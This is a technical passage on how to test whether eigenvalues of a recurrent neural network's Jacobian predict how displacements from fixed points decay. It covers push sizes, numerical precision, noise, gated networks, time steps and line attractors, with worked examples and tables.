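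Rounding error also limits how small the displacement can be. When a program estimates a derivative from a displacement of size ε, the error from the dropped terms is proportional to ε, while the rounding error is proportional to the machine precision divided by ε. *HYMOR* (2026), a software package for analyzing the stability of hypersonic flow, balances the two in double precision with a default displacement of 10⁻⁸, the square root of the machine precision of about 10⁻¹⁶. By the same rule, a state with values near 1 needs a displacement of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ in single precision.

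Measuring a decay requires a larger push, because the response shrinks while the rounding error does not. After five time constants, 0.7% of the push is left. Measuring that remainder to within 1% requires a push about 15,000 times larger than the rounding error, or about 10⁻³ in single precision and 10⁻¹² in double precision.

Rounding in a low-precision format can erase a small displacement. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied small recurrent models that solve Sudoku, and displaced their states by 10⁻⁴ of the state's length. The models normally run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with rounding errors of up to 0.4%, so a change of about 0.01% in each value would mostly be lost. The researchers ran the Jacobian analysis in 32 bits.

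Some networks also run with random noise. The tester can switch it off, or use the same random numbers in the pushed and unpushed runs so that the noise cancels in the linearized model. If neither is possible, the tester has to average many runs. If the noise in the reading has standard deviation σ, measuring the initial response to within 10% takes about 200 pairs of runs for a push of size σ and about 20,000 for a push of σ/10.

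*Reliability of a nonlinear fluctuation-dissipation relation as a test of Markovianity* (Podhaisky, Sokolov and colleagues, 2026) found that a response of about one standard deviation works best in a related problem. The test in that paper checks whether a noisy system's future depends only on its present state, by comparing its spontaneous fluctuations with its response when a constant force ends. Stronger forces made the result less reliable because the nonlinear quantity it measures takes extreme values when the force is strong. In the displacement test, by contrast, a larger push always stands out more clearly from the noise, and the network's nonlinearity sets the upper limit.

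### Limits on large pushes

The inequalities compare terms at a single moment, but a decay measurement lasts for many steps, and the effect of curvature accumulates. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) expands a disturbance to second order and finds that the second-order part follows a linear recursion with an added term that is quadratic in the first-order part. For a single mode whose quadratic term is b times the square of its reading, this gives

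mₖ ≈ ελᵏ [1 + bε(1 − λᵏ)/(λ(1 − λ))].

Over a long recording, the factor that multiplies bε approaches 4 for λ = 0.5 and about 1,000 for λ = 0.999. If the curvature is the same along both modes, a push along the slow mode therefore has to be about 250 times smaller than one along the fast mode to give the same relative error.

A push that grows before it decays has to be small enough to stay in the linear range at its peak. In the attention-based model that Krishna and colleagues tested, a push along the most-stretched direction at a solved state initially grew by a median factor of about 28. A push of 10⁻⁴ of the state's length therefore reached about 0.3%, but a push of 1% would reach 28% if the growth stayed linear. At states where the model had not yet solved the puzzle, pushes of 10⁻⁴ in every tested direction grew as large as the state within 16 steps. Staying in the linear range for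 that long would take much smaller pushes and probably higher precision.

Linearization can also fail where the quadratic term is zero. The activation function tanh has no curvature at zero, but moving its input from 0 to 1 changes its output by 0.76, while the linear term predicts a change of 1. *Lyapunov and Reversibility error invariant indicators* (2025) uses a safer criterion, which requires the remainder after the linear term to be much smaller than the linear term. This is easy to check in a trained network, because one evaluation of F gives the remainder, F(xₛ + δ) − F(xₛ) − Jδ.

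If the network has several attractors, a large push can move the state into another attractor's basin, the set of states that eventually settle there. Sussillo and Barak observed this in their memory network when they raised the strength of an input pulse from 0 to 1. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle point, until the network switched to a different memory. A state pushed almost to the boundary between basins lingers near the saddle before it returns, so the measured decay is much too slow. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that traces such boundaries by finding the states that converge to a saddle.

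Their method applies to networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each region of states where the same units are active. The quadratic term is zero there, so the second inequality sets no upper limit, and the linearized model is exact until a unit switches on or off. Let pᵢ be the input to unit i at the fixed point and sᵢ the rate at which that input changes with the displacement ε. Unit i switches at ε = −pᵢ/sᵢ, and the smallest positive value across units is the limit for that direction. The opposite direction usually has a different limit.

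If the eigenvalue is real and between 0 and 1, the displaced state moves straight back toward the fixed point, so the tester only needs to check which units are active at the start. If the eigenvalue is negative or complex, or the displacement contains several modes, the tester has to check the active units at every step. In a large network some units are usually close to their thresholds, and the first switch may barely change the response, so it is worth reporting how many units switch as well as the first switching point.

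ReLU networks without bias terms are a special case. ARC, an AI alignment research group, describes a trained network with two ReLU units and ten parameters whose output is piecewise linear, with rays from the origin separating the pieces in the plane of its two inputs. Multiplying both inputs by the same positive factor therefore keeps them in the same piece. Likewise, when the input to such a network is zero, multiplying its state by a positive factor keeps the state in the same piece. At the zero state, every unit is exactly at its threshold, so the Jacobian generally does not exist. The response is still proportional to the size of the displacement, however large or small, but a displacement in the opposite direction can have a completely different effect.

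### Sweeping the size in both directions

It is usually easier to measure the usable range than to calculate it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the states that the network visits during its task, and compute the left-eigenvector reading ℓ · (x − xₛ) for each. The standard deviation of these readings is a natural unit for ε.
2. Push the state by +ε and −ε along the right eigenvector, with sizes from about 10⁻⁵ of that unit to a few times the unit, and also do one run without a push.
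3. At several fixed times after the push, divide the response by ε, and look for the range of sizes over which the result stays constant.
4. Compute half the difference between the two pushed runs, and their average.

The first step matters because absolute sizes are hard to compare between networks. A push of size 1 spread evenly over 1,000 units moves each by only about 0.03. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), the push adds a random number with standard deviation ε to each hidden value, so its typical length is ε times the square root of the number of hidden values.

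The fourth step separates the linear response from other effects. Let D₊ and D₋ be the displacements from xₛ at the same time after pushes of +ε and −ε. Expanding them in powers of ε gives

(D₊ − D₋)/2 = εA + ε³C + …

(D₊ + D₋)/2 = D₀ + ε²B + …

Here A is the linear response, B and C are the quadratic and cubic effects, and D₀ is the drift without a push. Taking half the difference between the runs with equal and opposite pushes cancels the drift and the quadratic effect. Averaging those runs leaves only the drift and the quadratic effect, and subtracting the unpushed run then removes the drift.

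The equation dx/dt = x − x³ can illustrate a sweep of displacement sizes. Its fixed points at 1 and −1 are attracting, and the one at 0 is unstable. The eigenvalue at x = 1 is −2, so under the linearization a fraction 0.368 of the displacement should remain after one time constant, which is 0.5 time units. The table gives the exact results.

| Size of push ε | Fraction left, push up | Fraction left, push down | Half the difference, divided by ε | Average displacement |
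|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.364 | 0.371 | 0.368 | −0.00004 |
| 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.405 | 0.370 | −0.0035 |
| 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.621 | 0.432 | −0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.186 | 0.929 | 0.558 | −0.33 |
| 1.1 | 0.166 | 1.058 | 0.612 | −0.49 |

At a size of 0.1, the response to each single push differs from the prediction by about 10%, but the estimate from the pair differs by less than 1%. The average grows about a hundredfold when the push grows tenfold, as expected for a quadratic effect. The second inequality allows pushes of up to 0.67 in this system, but at 0.5 the pair's error is already 17%. At small sizes, the cubic effect causes most of the pair's remaining error, and halving ε reduces that error by a factor of about four.

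In the last row, the downward push of 1.1 crosses the unstable point, and the state never returns to x = 1. Half the difference between the runs still gives 0.612, which looks like an ordinary slow decay, so the tester should inspect both runs before combining them.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024) ran a sweep of this kind on a different system in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*. They treated a whole training run as a map from a network's initial weights to its final weights, and displaced the initial weights along singular vectors of that map's Jacobian, with sizes from 10⁻³ to 10³. They measured the response both in the predicted direction and at right angles to it, where it should be zero if the map is linear.

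The linear prediction held over the entire range along a direction that training leaves almost unchanged, but failed between 0.1 and 1 along the most-stretched direction. The response at right angles to the most-stretched direction was already growing quickly at smaller sizes. Someone testing a recurrent network can look for the same early sign of failure by tracking how much of the displacement lies off the eigenvector.

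Sometimes no range of displacement sizes gives a constant ratio, because curvature starts to change the ratio before the response exceeds the rounding error or the leftover movement. The tester then cannot measure the eigenvalue at that point and needs higher numerical precision or a point with a lower q.

### Very small pushes and task-sized pushes

At an exact fixed point of a smooth, noise-free network, a small enough displacement must evolve as the Jacobian predicts over any fixed number of steps, by the definition of a derivative. A match therefore confirms that the fixed point, the eigenvectors and the code are right. It does not show that the linear account explains how the network performs its task, because the task may take the state much farther from the fixed point.

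One can address that question with pushes as large as the spread of states during the task. It is useful to report the largest push at which the response is still proportional, divided by the standard deviation from step 1. At a ratio of 0.05, the linear model covers only a small part of what the network does along that direction, while at 3 it covers nearly all of it. The linear term's twofold margin over the quadratic term in Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network supports using the linear model at task-sized distances, but the quadratic term can still change the velocity by up to half as much as the linear term does.

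Small and large displacements can produce opposite results. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random disturbances to single layers of the language model LLaMA-2-7B and tracked them through the later layers. Disturbances 10⁻⁴ the size of the layer's output kept growing relative to the output, whichever layer they were added to. At 10⁻², disturbances to the middle and late layers shrank. The researchers attribute the growth to the model's local Jacobians and the shrinking to its nonlinear parts.

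This model is not a recurrent network, and its layers all have different weights, so the result only illustrates how much the size of a disturbance can matter. The result for small disturbances may also be a numerical artifact. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two behaviors rules this out, but rounding errors could produce a smooth transition too. In 16-bit arithmetic, these errors can be larger than a disturbance of 10⁻⁴, so the result for small disturbances needs to be checked at higher precision.

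Very large pushes mostly measure where the basin boundaries are. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, trained networks to remember a left or right cue during a delay. They applied pushes of several sizes to the state during the delay and recorded how often the network switched to the other choice. In networks trained to keep their activity low, some directions that accounted for little of the normal variation strongly affected the choice. A push of a given absolute size is many standard deviations long in such a direction, so comparisons between directions depend on how the tester scales the pushes. The switching rate also does not measure a time constant, and a large push can reverse a network's memory even when the eigenvalues accurately describe the dynamics near its fixed point.

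## Running the test and measuring the decay time

The test starts two copies of a network at the same fixed point, displaces one of them, and measures how fast the difference between them shrinks. Once the tester has chosen the size of the push, the steps are:

1. Refine the fixed point until the state is nearly still.
2. Hold the input at the same value in the search, the Jacobian and both runs.
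3. Compute the Jacobian J of the exact update that the program simulates.
4. Choose modes from across the spectrum, including slow ones, fast ones and complex pairs.
5. Displace one copy along the right eigenvector and run both copies with the same noise.
6. Subtract the undisplaced copy from the displaced one at every step.
7. Project the difference on the left eigenvector.
8. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this reading and compare its slope with ln|λ|.

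In the pseudocode below, G(x, u, n) is one step of the simulated network with input u and noise n.

```
x_s    = refine(x_guess, u)            # make |G(x, u, 0) - x| small
J      = jacobian of G(x, u, 0) at x_s
lam, R = eig(J)                        # columns of R: right eigenvectors
L      = inverse(R)                    # rows of L: left eigenvectors

for a in chosen_modes:
    c = 1 if lam[a] is real, else 2    # 2 adds the conjugate mode
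    x = x_s + eps * real(R[:, a])      # displaced copy
    y = x_s                            # undisplaced copy
    for k = 0 ... K:
        d       = x - y
        z       = L[a, :] · d          # no complex conjugation
        m[k]    = |z|
        leak[k] = |d - c * real(z * R[:, a])| / |d|
        n       = new noise sample
        x, y    = G(x, u, n), G(y, u, n)
    slope = slope of log(m[k]) against k, while m[k] is well above the error floor
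    report slope, log|lam[a]|, leak
```

Running the program again with −eps displaces the state in the opposite direction. A linear system with a known answer is a good first test of the program. For the non-normal 2×2 example used earlier, it should return time constants of 9.5 and 4.5 steps and a leak of zero.

### The fixed point and the Jacobian

Researchers use very different tolerances when they search for fixed points. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring dynamics from neural recordings, used 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for motor cortex recordings. The default in mrnntorch's *elman_fp_finder*, a fixed-point search tool, is 10⁻¹².

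Such numbers are hard to compare because definitions of q differ. Yamaguti and Nakamura define q as the squared movement per step, so their limit of 10⁻¹⁰ allows a movement of 10⁻⁵. Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide the squared movement by the number of units, so their limit of 10⁻⁸ would allow a movement of about 0.003 in a network of 1,000 units. Reporting the movement itself, |G(x, u) − x|, avoids the confusion.

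Numerical precision limits how close the search can get to a fixed point. In single precision, rounding alone can move a state of 1,000 values near 1 by roughly 10⁻⁶ per step, which is about what a tolerance of 10⁻¹² allows. A stricter search needs double precision. A few steps of Newton's method, each of which adds (I − J)⁻¹(G(x, u) − x) to the state, then usually bring the point much closer. The inverse becomes unreliable if an eigenvalue of J is close to 1, as on a line attractor. In that case, it is better to keep the slow point the optimizer found and use the undisplaced copy to remove its movement.

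Automatic differentiation computes J from the same code that runs the network, so the Jacobian and the simulation are always based on the same update. The toolbox by Golub and Sussillo accepts any differentiable update function and returns the Jacobian at each fixed point. Another package, RNNToolkit, returns eigenvalues and right eigenvectors but no left ones, so the tester has to invert the matrix of right eigenvectors to get the left ones. Inverting the matrix also avoids a problem with complex modes, because some software returns left eigenvectors in complex-conjugated form. *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* (Greenbaum, Li and Overton, 2019) describes this convention as common but not universal.

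In a small network the tester can push along every mode, but in a large one the tester may need to sample. Sampling modes evenly over the logarithm of the time constant covers the spectrum better than sampling at random, because most randomly chosen modes would be fast. If |λ| is below about 0.1, the push decays too quickly to fit a line, and the tester has to use the ratio of the first two readings instead.

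### How long to run

The slowest mode that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their LSTM has a time constant of about 1,000 steps, but the average review they used has only about 175 words, or 175 steps. Over that many steps, the push should shrink to e^(−0.175), or 84% of its original size. A loss of 16% is too small to determine the time constant well. The table shows the time constant the tester would compute from the first and last readings if the last were 5% too high or too low relative to the first.

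| Length of run (steps) | Left at the end | Estimated time constant (true value 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 84% | 773 to 1,387 |
| 500 | 61% | 907 to 1,108 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 951 to 1,051 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 983 to 1,017 |

In the shortest run, an error of 19% would hide the decay completely. Fitting a line through all the readings averages out errors that vary randomly from step to step, but not errors that build up in one direction, such as those from curvature or a slightly wrong Jacobian. For the next two modes, with time constants of about 100 steps, 175 steps are enough because the same 5% error gives estimates of 97 to 103.

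Because the input is constant, the tester can run the network for much longer than the task lasts. A run of three time constants is a reasonable target, as long as the undisplaced copy stays near its starting point. If that copy drifts away, the tester can instead measure the fraction of the push left at the end of a task-length run and compare it with the linearized model's prediction. After 175 steps, the model predicts 70% for a time constant of 500 steps, 84% for 1,000 and 100% for a mode that never decays. A measurement accurate to 5% can distinguish 500 from 1,000, but not 1,000 from 1,300.

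A run can also be too long for a fast mode. Once the reading falls to the level of the rounding error, its logarithm stops falling, and a line fitted through the flat part overestimates the time constant. A simple rule is to use only readings at least ten times the rounding error and to check on a plot that their logarithms fall in a straight line over time.

The tester should fit a line to the logarithm of the reading, not of its square. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) tracks two copies of a network by the squared distance between them, which changes at twice the exponential rate of the distance. For a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9, fitting the squared reading would give a time constant of 4.7 steps instead of 9.5.

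For slow modes, the slope is a better basis for comparison than the time constant. For example, a slope of −0.001 with an uncertainty of 0.001 is compatible with a time constant of 500 steps and also with no decay at all, so the measurement gives only a lower limit of 500 steps on the time constant.

### What to report

The main result is a plot of measured against predicted time constants for all the modes tested, on logarithmic axes. The tester should also give the ratio of measured to predicted slope, because the correlation would be perfect even if every measured time were half the predicted one. The report should include the modes that the tester could not fit, since leaving them out would make the agreement look better than it is.

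The leak is the length of the part of the difference that lies outside the displaced mode, divided by the length of the whole difference. In the linearized model, it stays at zero after a push along an eigenvector. Readings from the other left eigenvectors show which other modes the difference has spread into. The leak can exceed 1 when the Jacobian is non-normal, because the parts inside and outside the displaced mode can both be long and nearly cancel.

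Even a small leak matters if it goes from a fast mode into a slow one. Suppose a push along a mode with λ = 0.5 puts 1% of its size into a mode with λ = 0.99. After seven steps, 0.8% of the push remains in the fast mode and 0.9% in the slow one. From then on the state recovers slowly, even though the reading for the fast mode still decays as predicted.

The tester should also report how the results vary between fixed points and between networks trained from different random seeds. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 fixed points per architecture, and Abulikemu and colleagues computed eigenvalues at 100 slow points per network and delay. The number of independent samples is smaller than these counts, because points in the same network share the same weights and neighboring points on a line attractor have nearly the same Jacobian. A fair summary gives the median ratio and its range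 within each network, and the spread of the medians across networks. Search results also contain duplicates, which mrnntorch can remove using a uniqueness tolerance that defaults to 0.001.

### Controls

**Pushes of equal size in random directions** show whether the eigenvector is special. Suppose a network has 100 units and perpendicular eigenvectors, with one eigenvalue of 0.99 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.5. After ten steps, about 90% of a push along the slow eigenvector is left, but only about 9% of a typical random push. After that, both shrink by 1% per step, because only the slow mode remains of the random push. The tester therefore has to compare the early steps or the total fraction left, not the late slopes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues similarly used random directions as a baseline for how closely the slowest eigenvector aligned with the line of fixed points.

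Repeating the push in an untrained network is a control that shows whether a slow recovery is a product of training. The tester finds a fixed point of the network with its initial weights and applies the same push there, as well as a separate push along the untrained network's slowest eigenvector. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* compares eigenvalue-based time constants before and after training.

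The control is especially important for networks with gates, units that regulate how much of the old state the network keeps. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, show that such networks can have many slow modes before any training. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), for example, an update gate z sets the share of its old value that each unit keeps. At the zero state of a large untrained GRU, the eigenvalues fill a disc centered on z with radius (1 − z)ra, where r is the value of the reset gate and a is the scale of the recurrent weights. With z = 0.98, r = 0.5 and a = 1, the radius is 0.01, and every mode has a time constant between about 33 and 100 steps. A slow recovery in a trained GRU is therefore weak evidence that training created a memory.

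The tester also repeats the whole procedure at a point that is not a fixed point, taken from the middle of the task, where the network's state is changing quickly. The tester holds the input constant and recomputes the Jacobian there. The Jacobian changes as the state moves, so its eigenvalues should predict the decay less well than they do at a fixed point. If they predict it equally well, the network may be nearly linear over the whole region, or the run may be too short to show the difference. Either way, the match at the fixed point is not evidence that the fixed point matters.

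### The time step

A continuous-time equation and its simulation have slightly different time constants. Most programs simulate these networks with Euler's method, which adds the velocity multiplied by a time step Δt to the state. A mode with rate λ is then multiplied by 1 + λΔt at each step, while the exact solution multiplies it by e^(λΔt). For λ = −2 and Δt = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8, and the time constant is

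τ = −0.1/ln 0.8 = 0.448,

although the continuous formula gives 0.5. A tester who compared the simulation with 0.5 would find a mismatch of 10% that has nothing to do with linearization. The error grows quickly with the step:

| Time step Δt | Multiplier per step | Behavior of a mode with rate −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | Time constant 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Time constant 0.448 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Time constant 0.361 |
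| 0.5 | 0 | Vanishes in one step |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | Time constant 1.08, sign alternates |
| 1 | −1 | Never decays, sign alternates |

Euler's method is more likely to make rotating modes unstable. A mode with λ = −0.1 + 2i should decay with a time constant of 10, but with Δt = 0.1, the magnitude of 1 + λΔt is 1.01, so the simulated mode grows by 1% per step. It decays only if the step is below about 0.05. *Advancing Spatio-Temporal Processing in Spiking Neural Networks through Adaptation* (2024) describes the same problem in a spiking neuron model, where the method pushes eigenvalues past the stability boundary for some parameter values.

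Caruso and Jarne (2023), in *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling*, point out that Euler's method keeps the fixed points of the continuous equation but can make a stable one unstable. A fixed point that is stable in the simulation is also stable in the continuous equation. They also prove that linearizing and discretizing give the same result in either order, so a tester who has the continuous Jacobian J can use I + ΔtJ as the Jacobian of an Euler simulation.

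Caruso and Jarne warn that the order generally matters for Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the velocity several times per step. At an exact fixed point it makes no difference, because the velocity is zero at every evaluation. At a slow point the two orders give slightly different matrices, so differentiating the complete simulated step is safest. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method is also much more accurate here, giving a time constant of 0.50001 with λ = −2 and Δt = 0.1.

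### Gated networks

The state of an LSTM with N units includes both cell and hidden values, so its Jacobian is a 2N × 2N matrix, and a push along an eigenvector has to change both kinds of values in the right proportion. In the equations that Can and colleagues use, each new cell value is the old one multiplied by a forget gate, plus new content that depends on the hidden values. The network then computes the new hidden value from the new cell value, so a push to the hidden values alone lasts only through its effect on the cell values.

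Take one LSTM unit whose forget and output gates are constant. Suppose that near the fixed point the forget gate is 0.9, the new cell value changes by 0.1 per unit of old hidden value, and the new hidden value changes by 0.5 per unit of new cell value. With the cell value first, the Jacobian is

J = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.45, 0.05]].

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0. The slow mode has a time constant of 19.5 steps and the right eigenvector (1, 0.5). A push of (1, 0.5) becomes (0.95, 0.475) after one step, as predicted. If the tester displaces only the hidden value, the push is (0, 0.5), which becomes (0.05, 0.025) after one step. Nearly all of the push is gone, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the network has no slow mode. A tester who also computed the Jacobian from the hidden value alone would not notice the error, because that Jacobian is 0.05 and the time constant it predicts,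 a third of a step, is consistent with the fast decay.

Software does not always prevent this mistake. Golub and Sussillo's toolbox requires both hidden and cell values as starting points for an LSTM. RNNToolkit can search for fixed points in LSTMs, but its linearization takes a single state vector. The tester needs a small function that joins the two sets of values into one vector, runs one step and joins the results again.

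In a GRU, the hidden values are the whole state, because the network recomputes its gates from them at every step. The update gate does not affect where the fixed points are, as Can and colleagues note, but it can strongly affect how the state recovers from a push. So two GRUs can have the same fixed point and very different time constants.

*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2021) studies a continuous-time network whose gates have their own dynamics. The state includes each unit's two gate variables, so the Jacobian is 3N × 3N and the push has to displace the gates as well. In any architecture, a saved vector is the full state if a network stopped and restarted from it continues exactly as it would have without the interruption.

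### Noisy networks

Neuroscientists often add random noise to a network at every step to imitate the variability of real neurons. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016) defines a noisy network as stable if two copies with the same weights and noise but different starting states converge. The displacement test compares a similar pair of runs. If the two runs receive different noise, their difference never shrinks to zero, and the fitted line becomes too flat.

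Even when runs share the same noise, their time constants can still differ from the noise-free ones. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) calculates the decay rates of a noisy network from the Jacobians along its path, because the noise keeps moving the state. In the random networks it studies, stronger noise pushed all the rates toward that of an isolated neuron. A slow mode may therefore decay faster in a noisy run than its eigenvalue at the noise-free fixed point predicts.

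Noise also changes where the network settles. A noisy network never stays in a single state, so *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) uses "fixed point" to mean the average state after the network has settled. The paper shows that noise shifts this average when units operate near a bend in their activation function. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of exactly zero outputs zero. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input raises the unit's average output to 0.04, because the unit cuts off negative inputs but passes positive ones.

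Eckstein and Srinivasan trained networks of 100 units to compute a sine or hyperbolic tangent function, with noise of this size inside the activation function. The networks were most accurate when the noise during testing roughly matched the noise during training. For each input, they located the fixed point with and without noise and passed the difference through the readout. The result approximately predicted the network's error without noise. They found that networks trained on maze navigation, memory and position-tracking tasks also performed better with noise than without it. Networks trained with noise outside the activation function performed best without noise, although noise can shift their fixed points too.

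Turning the noise off makes the displacement test a clean test of the linearized model, but the network may then operate at a point it does not normally use. If the tester leaves the noise on and starts from the noise-free fixed point, both copies drift toward the shifted average, and the Jacobian changes as they drift.

Noise can change the time constant a lot. One example is a single ReLU unit that feeds back to itself with a weight of 0.9, simulated with a step of 0.2 neural time constants, as in Eckstein and Srinivasan's networks. At each step, a small displacement is multiplied by 0.98 if the unit is active and by 0.8 if it is not, so the noise-free time constant is either 49.5 or 4.5 steps. If noise switches the unit on in a random half of the steps, the average factor is 0.89, and the time constant is 8.6 steps. The tester gets this value by averaging the readings over many runs before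 taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead gives 8.2 steps, so the tester has to state which came first.

The test is worth running both with and without noise. The noise-free version checks the linearized model at the noise-free fixed point. For the noisy version, the tester finds the shifted fixed point, averages the Jacobian over noise samples and compares the eigenvalues of that average with the average reading from many pairs of runs. Eckstein and Srinivasan found the shifted points by minimizing the expected movement, estimated from 300 noise samples at a time. Their search stopped at a movement of about 0.006 per step, compared with 0.00007 for the noise-free search, so the undisplaced copy is even more important in the noisy version.

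### Symptoms and likely causes

Nearly equal eigenvalues and non-normality can both make a prediction inaccurate. Non-normality makes the eigenvalues sensitive to small errors in the Jacobian. Nearly equal eigenvalues make the eigenvectors sensitive to these errors, and Greenbaum and colleagues show that the possible error in an eigenvector's direction grows as the gap to the nearest eigenvalue shrinks.

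Suppose the eigenvectors are perpendicular, two eigenvalues are 0.990 and 0.989, and the Jacobian has an error of 0.0001. The time constants are accurate to about 1%, but the computed eigenvectors can be wrong by about 6 degrees, so a push along one of them can contain about 10% of the other mode.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies leave the starting point at once | Wrong input | Compute \|G(x, u) − x\| with the input used in the runs |
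| Fast modes match, but the undisplaced copy drifts and slow modes do not match | Imperfect fixed point | Refine the point in double precision |
| The slope depends on the size or sign of the push | Push too large | Repeat with a smaller push |
| The leak goes mainly into one mode with a similar time constant | Nearly equal eigenvalues | Test the plane of both modes together |
| The total difference grows first, or tiny changes in J move the predicted slope | Non-normality | Compute the singular values of Jᵏ and the length of the left eigenvector |
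| Non-rotating modes decay too fast, and the error is largest for the fastest | Wrong time step, or the continuous formula | Differentiate the complete simulated step |
| The difference stops shrinking at a level that does not depend on the push | Different noise in the two copies | Reuse the same noise samples |
| The noise-free test matches, but the noisy one does not | Noise-shifted fixed point | Find the average state and average Jacobian with noise |
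| Every measured time constant is half the predicted one | Fit to the squared distance | Fit the reading itself |
| A slow LSTM mode almost vanishes in one step | Push to the hidden values only | Displace the hidden and cell values together |

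## Displacing the state along a line attractor and measuring drift

A line attractor lets a network remember a continuous quantity, such as an angle, by storing it as the state's position along the line. It therefore has to preserve displacements along the line, whereas an attracting fixed point eventually erases every small displacement. The tester has to confirm that a displacement along the line does not decay, which is harder than fitting a decay.

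### Two opposite predictions

At every point of an ideal line attractor, one mode neither grows nor decays, and its right eigenvector r points along the line. All other modes decay. A push across the line should therefore disappear, and a push along it should stay for as long as the network runs.

In *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, Burak and Fiete (2009) predict which displacements will last in a model of grid cells, neurons in a rat's brain that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. The model's activity forms a repeating pattern of blobs on a sheet of neurons. If the sheet's opposite edges are connected, shifting the whole pattern sideways gives another steady state, so such a shift should last. Rotating the pattern gives an unstable state, which relaxes within a few hundred milliseconds. Burak and Fiete expect a push with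 a large component along the attractor to move the state to the nearest point on it.

The linearized model agrees about the nearest point only if the Jacobian is normal. In general, what remains of a push δ₀ after the other modes have decayed is r(ℓ · δ₀), where ℓ is the left eigenvector of the slow mode. Take this network of two ReLU units:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − 2x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 0.5 − 0.5x₁)

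Its fixed points form the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). If the state starts at the middle of this line and is pushed 0.1 perpendicular to it, the push fades quickly, but the state returns to the line 0.075 away from where it started. To see the state decay back to its starting point, the tester has to push along the right eigenvector of a fast mode, here (2, 1), which is not perpendicular to the line.

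### What remains of an imperfect line attractor

Almost any change to a network's weights destroys an ideal line attractor, because the slow eigenvalue has to take one exact value at every point of the line. Training is therefore very unlikely to produce one. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) use Neil Fenichel's persistent manifold theorem to work out what a nearly correct network has instead.

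The theorem applies to a bounded line, ring or surface of fixed points in a smooth system, provided that nearby states approach it at a rate clearly above zero everywhere. If the dynamics change by a small amount ε, an attracting line, ring or surface of the same shape remains, at a distance from the original that is at most proportional to ε. A state on this attractor moves along it at a speed that is also at most proportional to ε, and can leave it only through the ends of a line. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular fixed point survives.

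Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the fastest drift along an attracting slow line has speed η, some change to the dynamics of size at most η would turn the line into an ideal attractor. The maximum drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from the ideal.

In the displacement test, a push across the line should therefore still decay at nearly the ideal rate. A push along the line should stay the same size or slowly shrink or grow.

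### A two-unit example

The simplest line attractor that Ságodi and colleagues analyze has two ReLU units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every point on the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a fixed point. While both units are active, the Jacobian has eigenvalue 0 in the direction (1, −1), along the line, and eigenvalue −2 in the direction (1, 1), across it.

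Weakening both inhibitory weights from −1 to −0.99 changes the eigenvalues to −0.01 and −1.99 and leaves a single attracting fixed point in the middle, at about (0.503, 0.503). A push of 0.1 along the line fades with a time constant of 100 time units, and a push of 0.1 across it fades with a time constant of 0.5. The line moves by only about 0.004.

The linearized model is exact here until a push along the line switches off a unit, which happens at a size of about 0.72 in either direction. A larger push moves the state past the end of the line, where the slow time constant no longer applies. A push of 1 shrinks to 0.72 within five time units, while the linearized model predicts that it would shrink only to 0.95.

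Strengthening the weights to −1.01 changes the eigenvalue along the line to +0.01 and turns the fixed point in the middle into a saddle. A push of 0.1 along the line now grows for about 194 time units, until one unit switches off and the state settles at an end of the line.

In a third case, one weight becomes weaker and the other stronger. No fixed point remains in the interior of the line, and the state drifts at a nearly constant speed toward the end where the less inhibited unit is active.

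| Weight onto unit 1 | Weight onto unit 2 | Eigenvalue along the line | Eigenvalue across the line | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | Stays where it is on the line |
| −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 | −1.99 | In the middle |
| −1.01 | −1.01 | 0.01 | −2.01 | At the end nearer to its start |
| −0.99 | −1.01 | −0.00005 | about −2 | At (1, 0), from every start |

Ságodi and colleagues calculate how often each outcome follows from small random changes to all four weights, including each unit's weight onto itself. A quarter of the changes produce two attracting fixed points with a saddle between them. The rest leave a single attracting fixed point, which, according to their conditions, lies at an end of the line twice as often as in its interior.

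The standard form of the theorem does not cover this network because ReLU units are not smooth at their thresholds. Ságodi and colleagues note that in non-smooth systems the line must also attract states from everywhere, which it does in this example.

### Why slow time constants are the hardest to match

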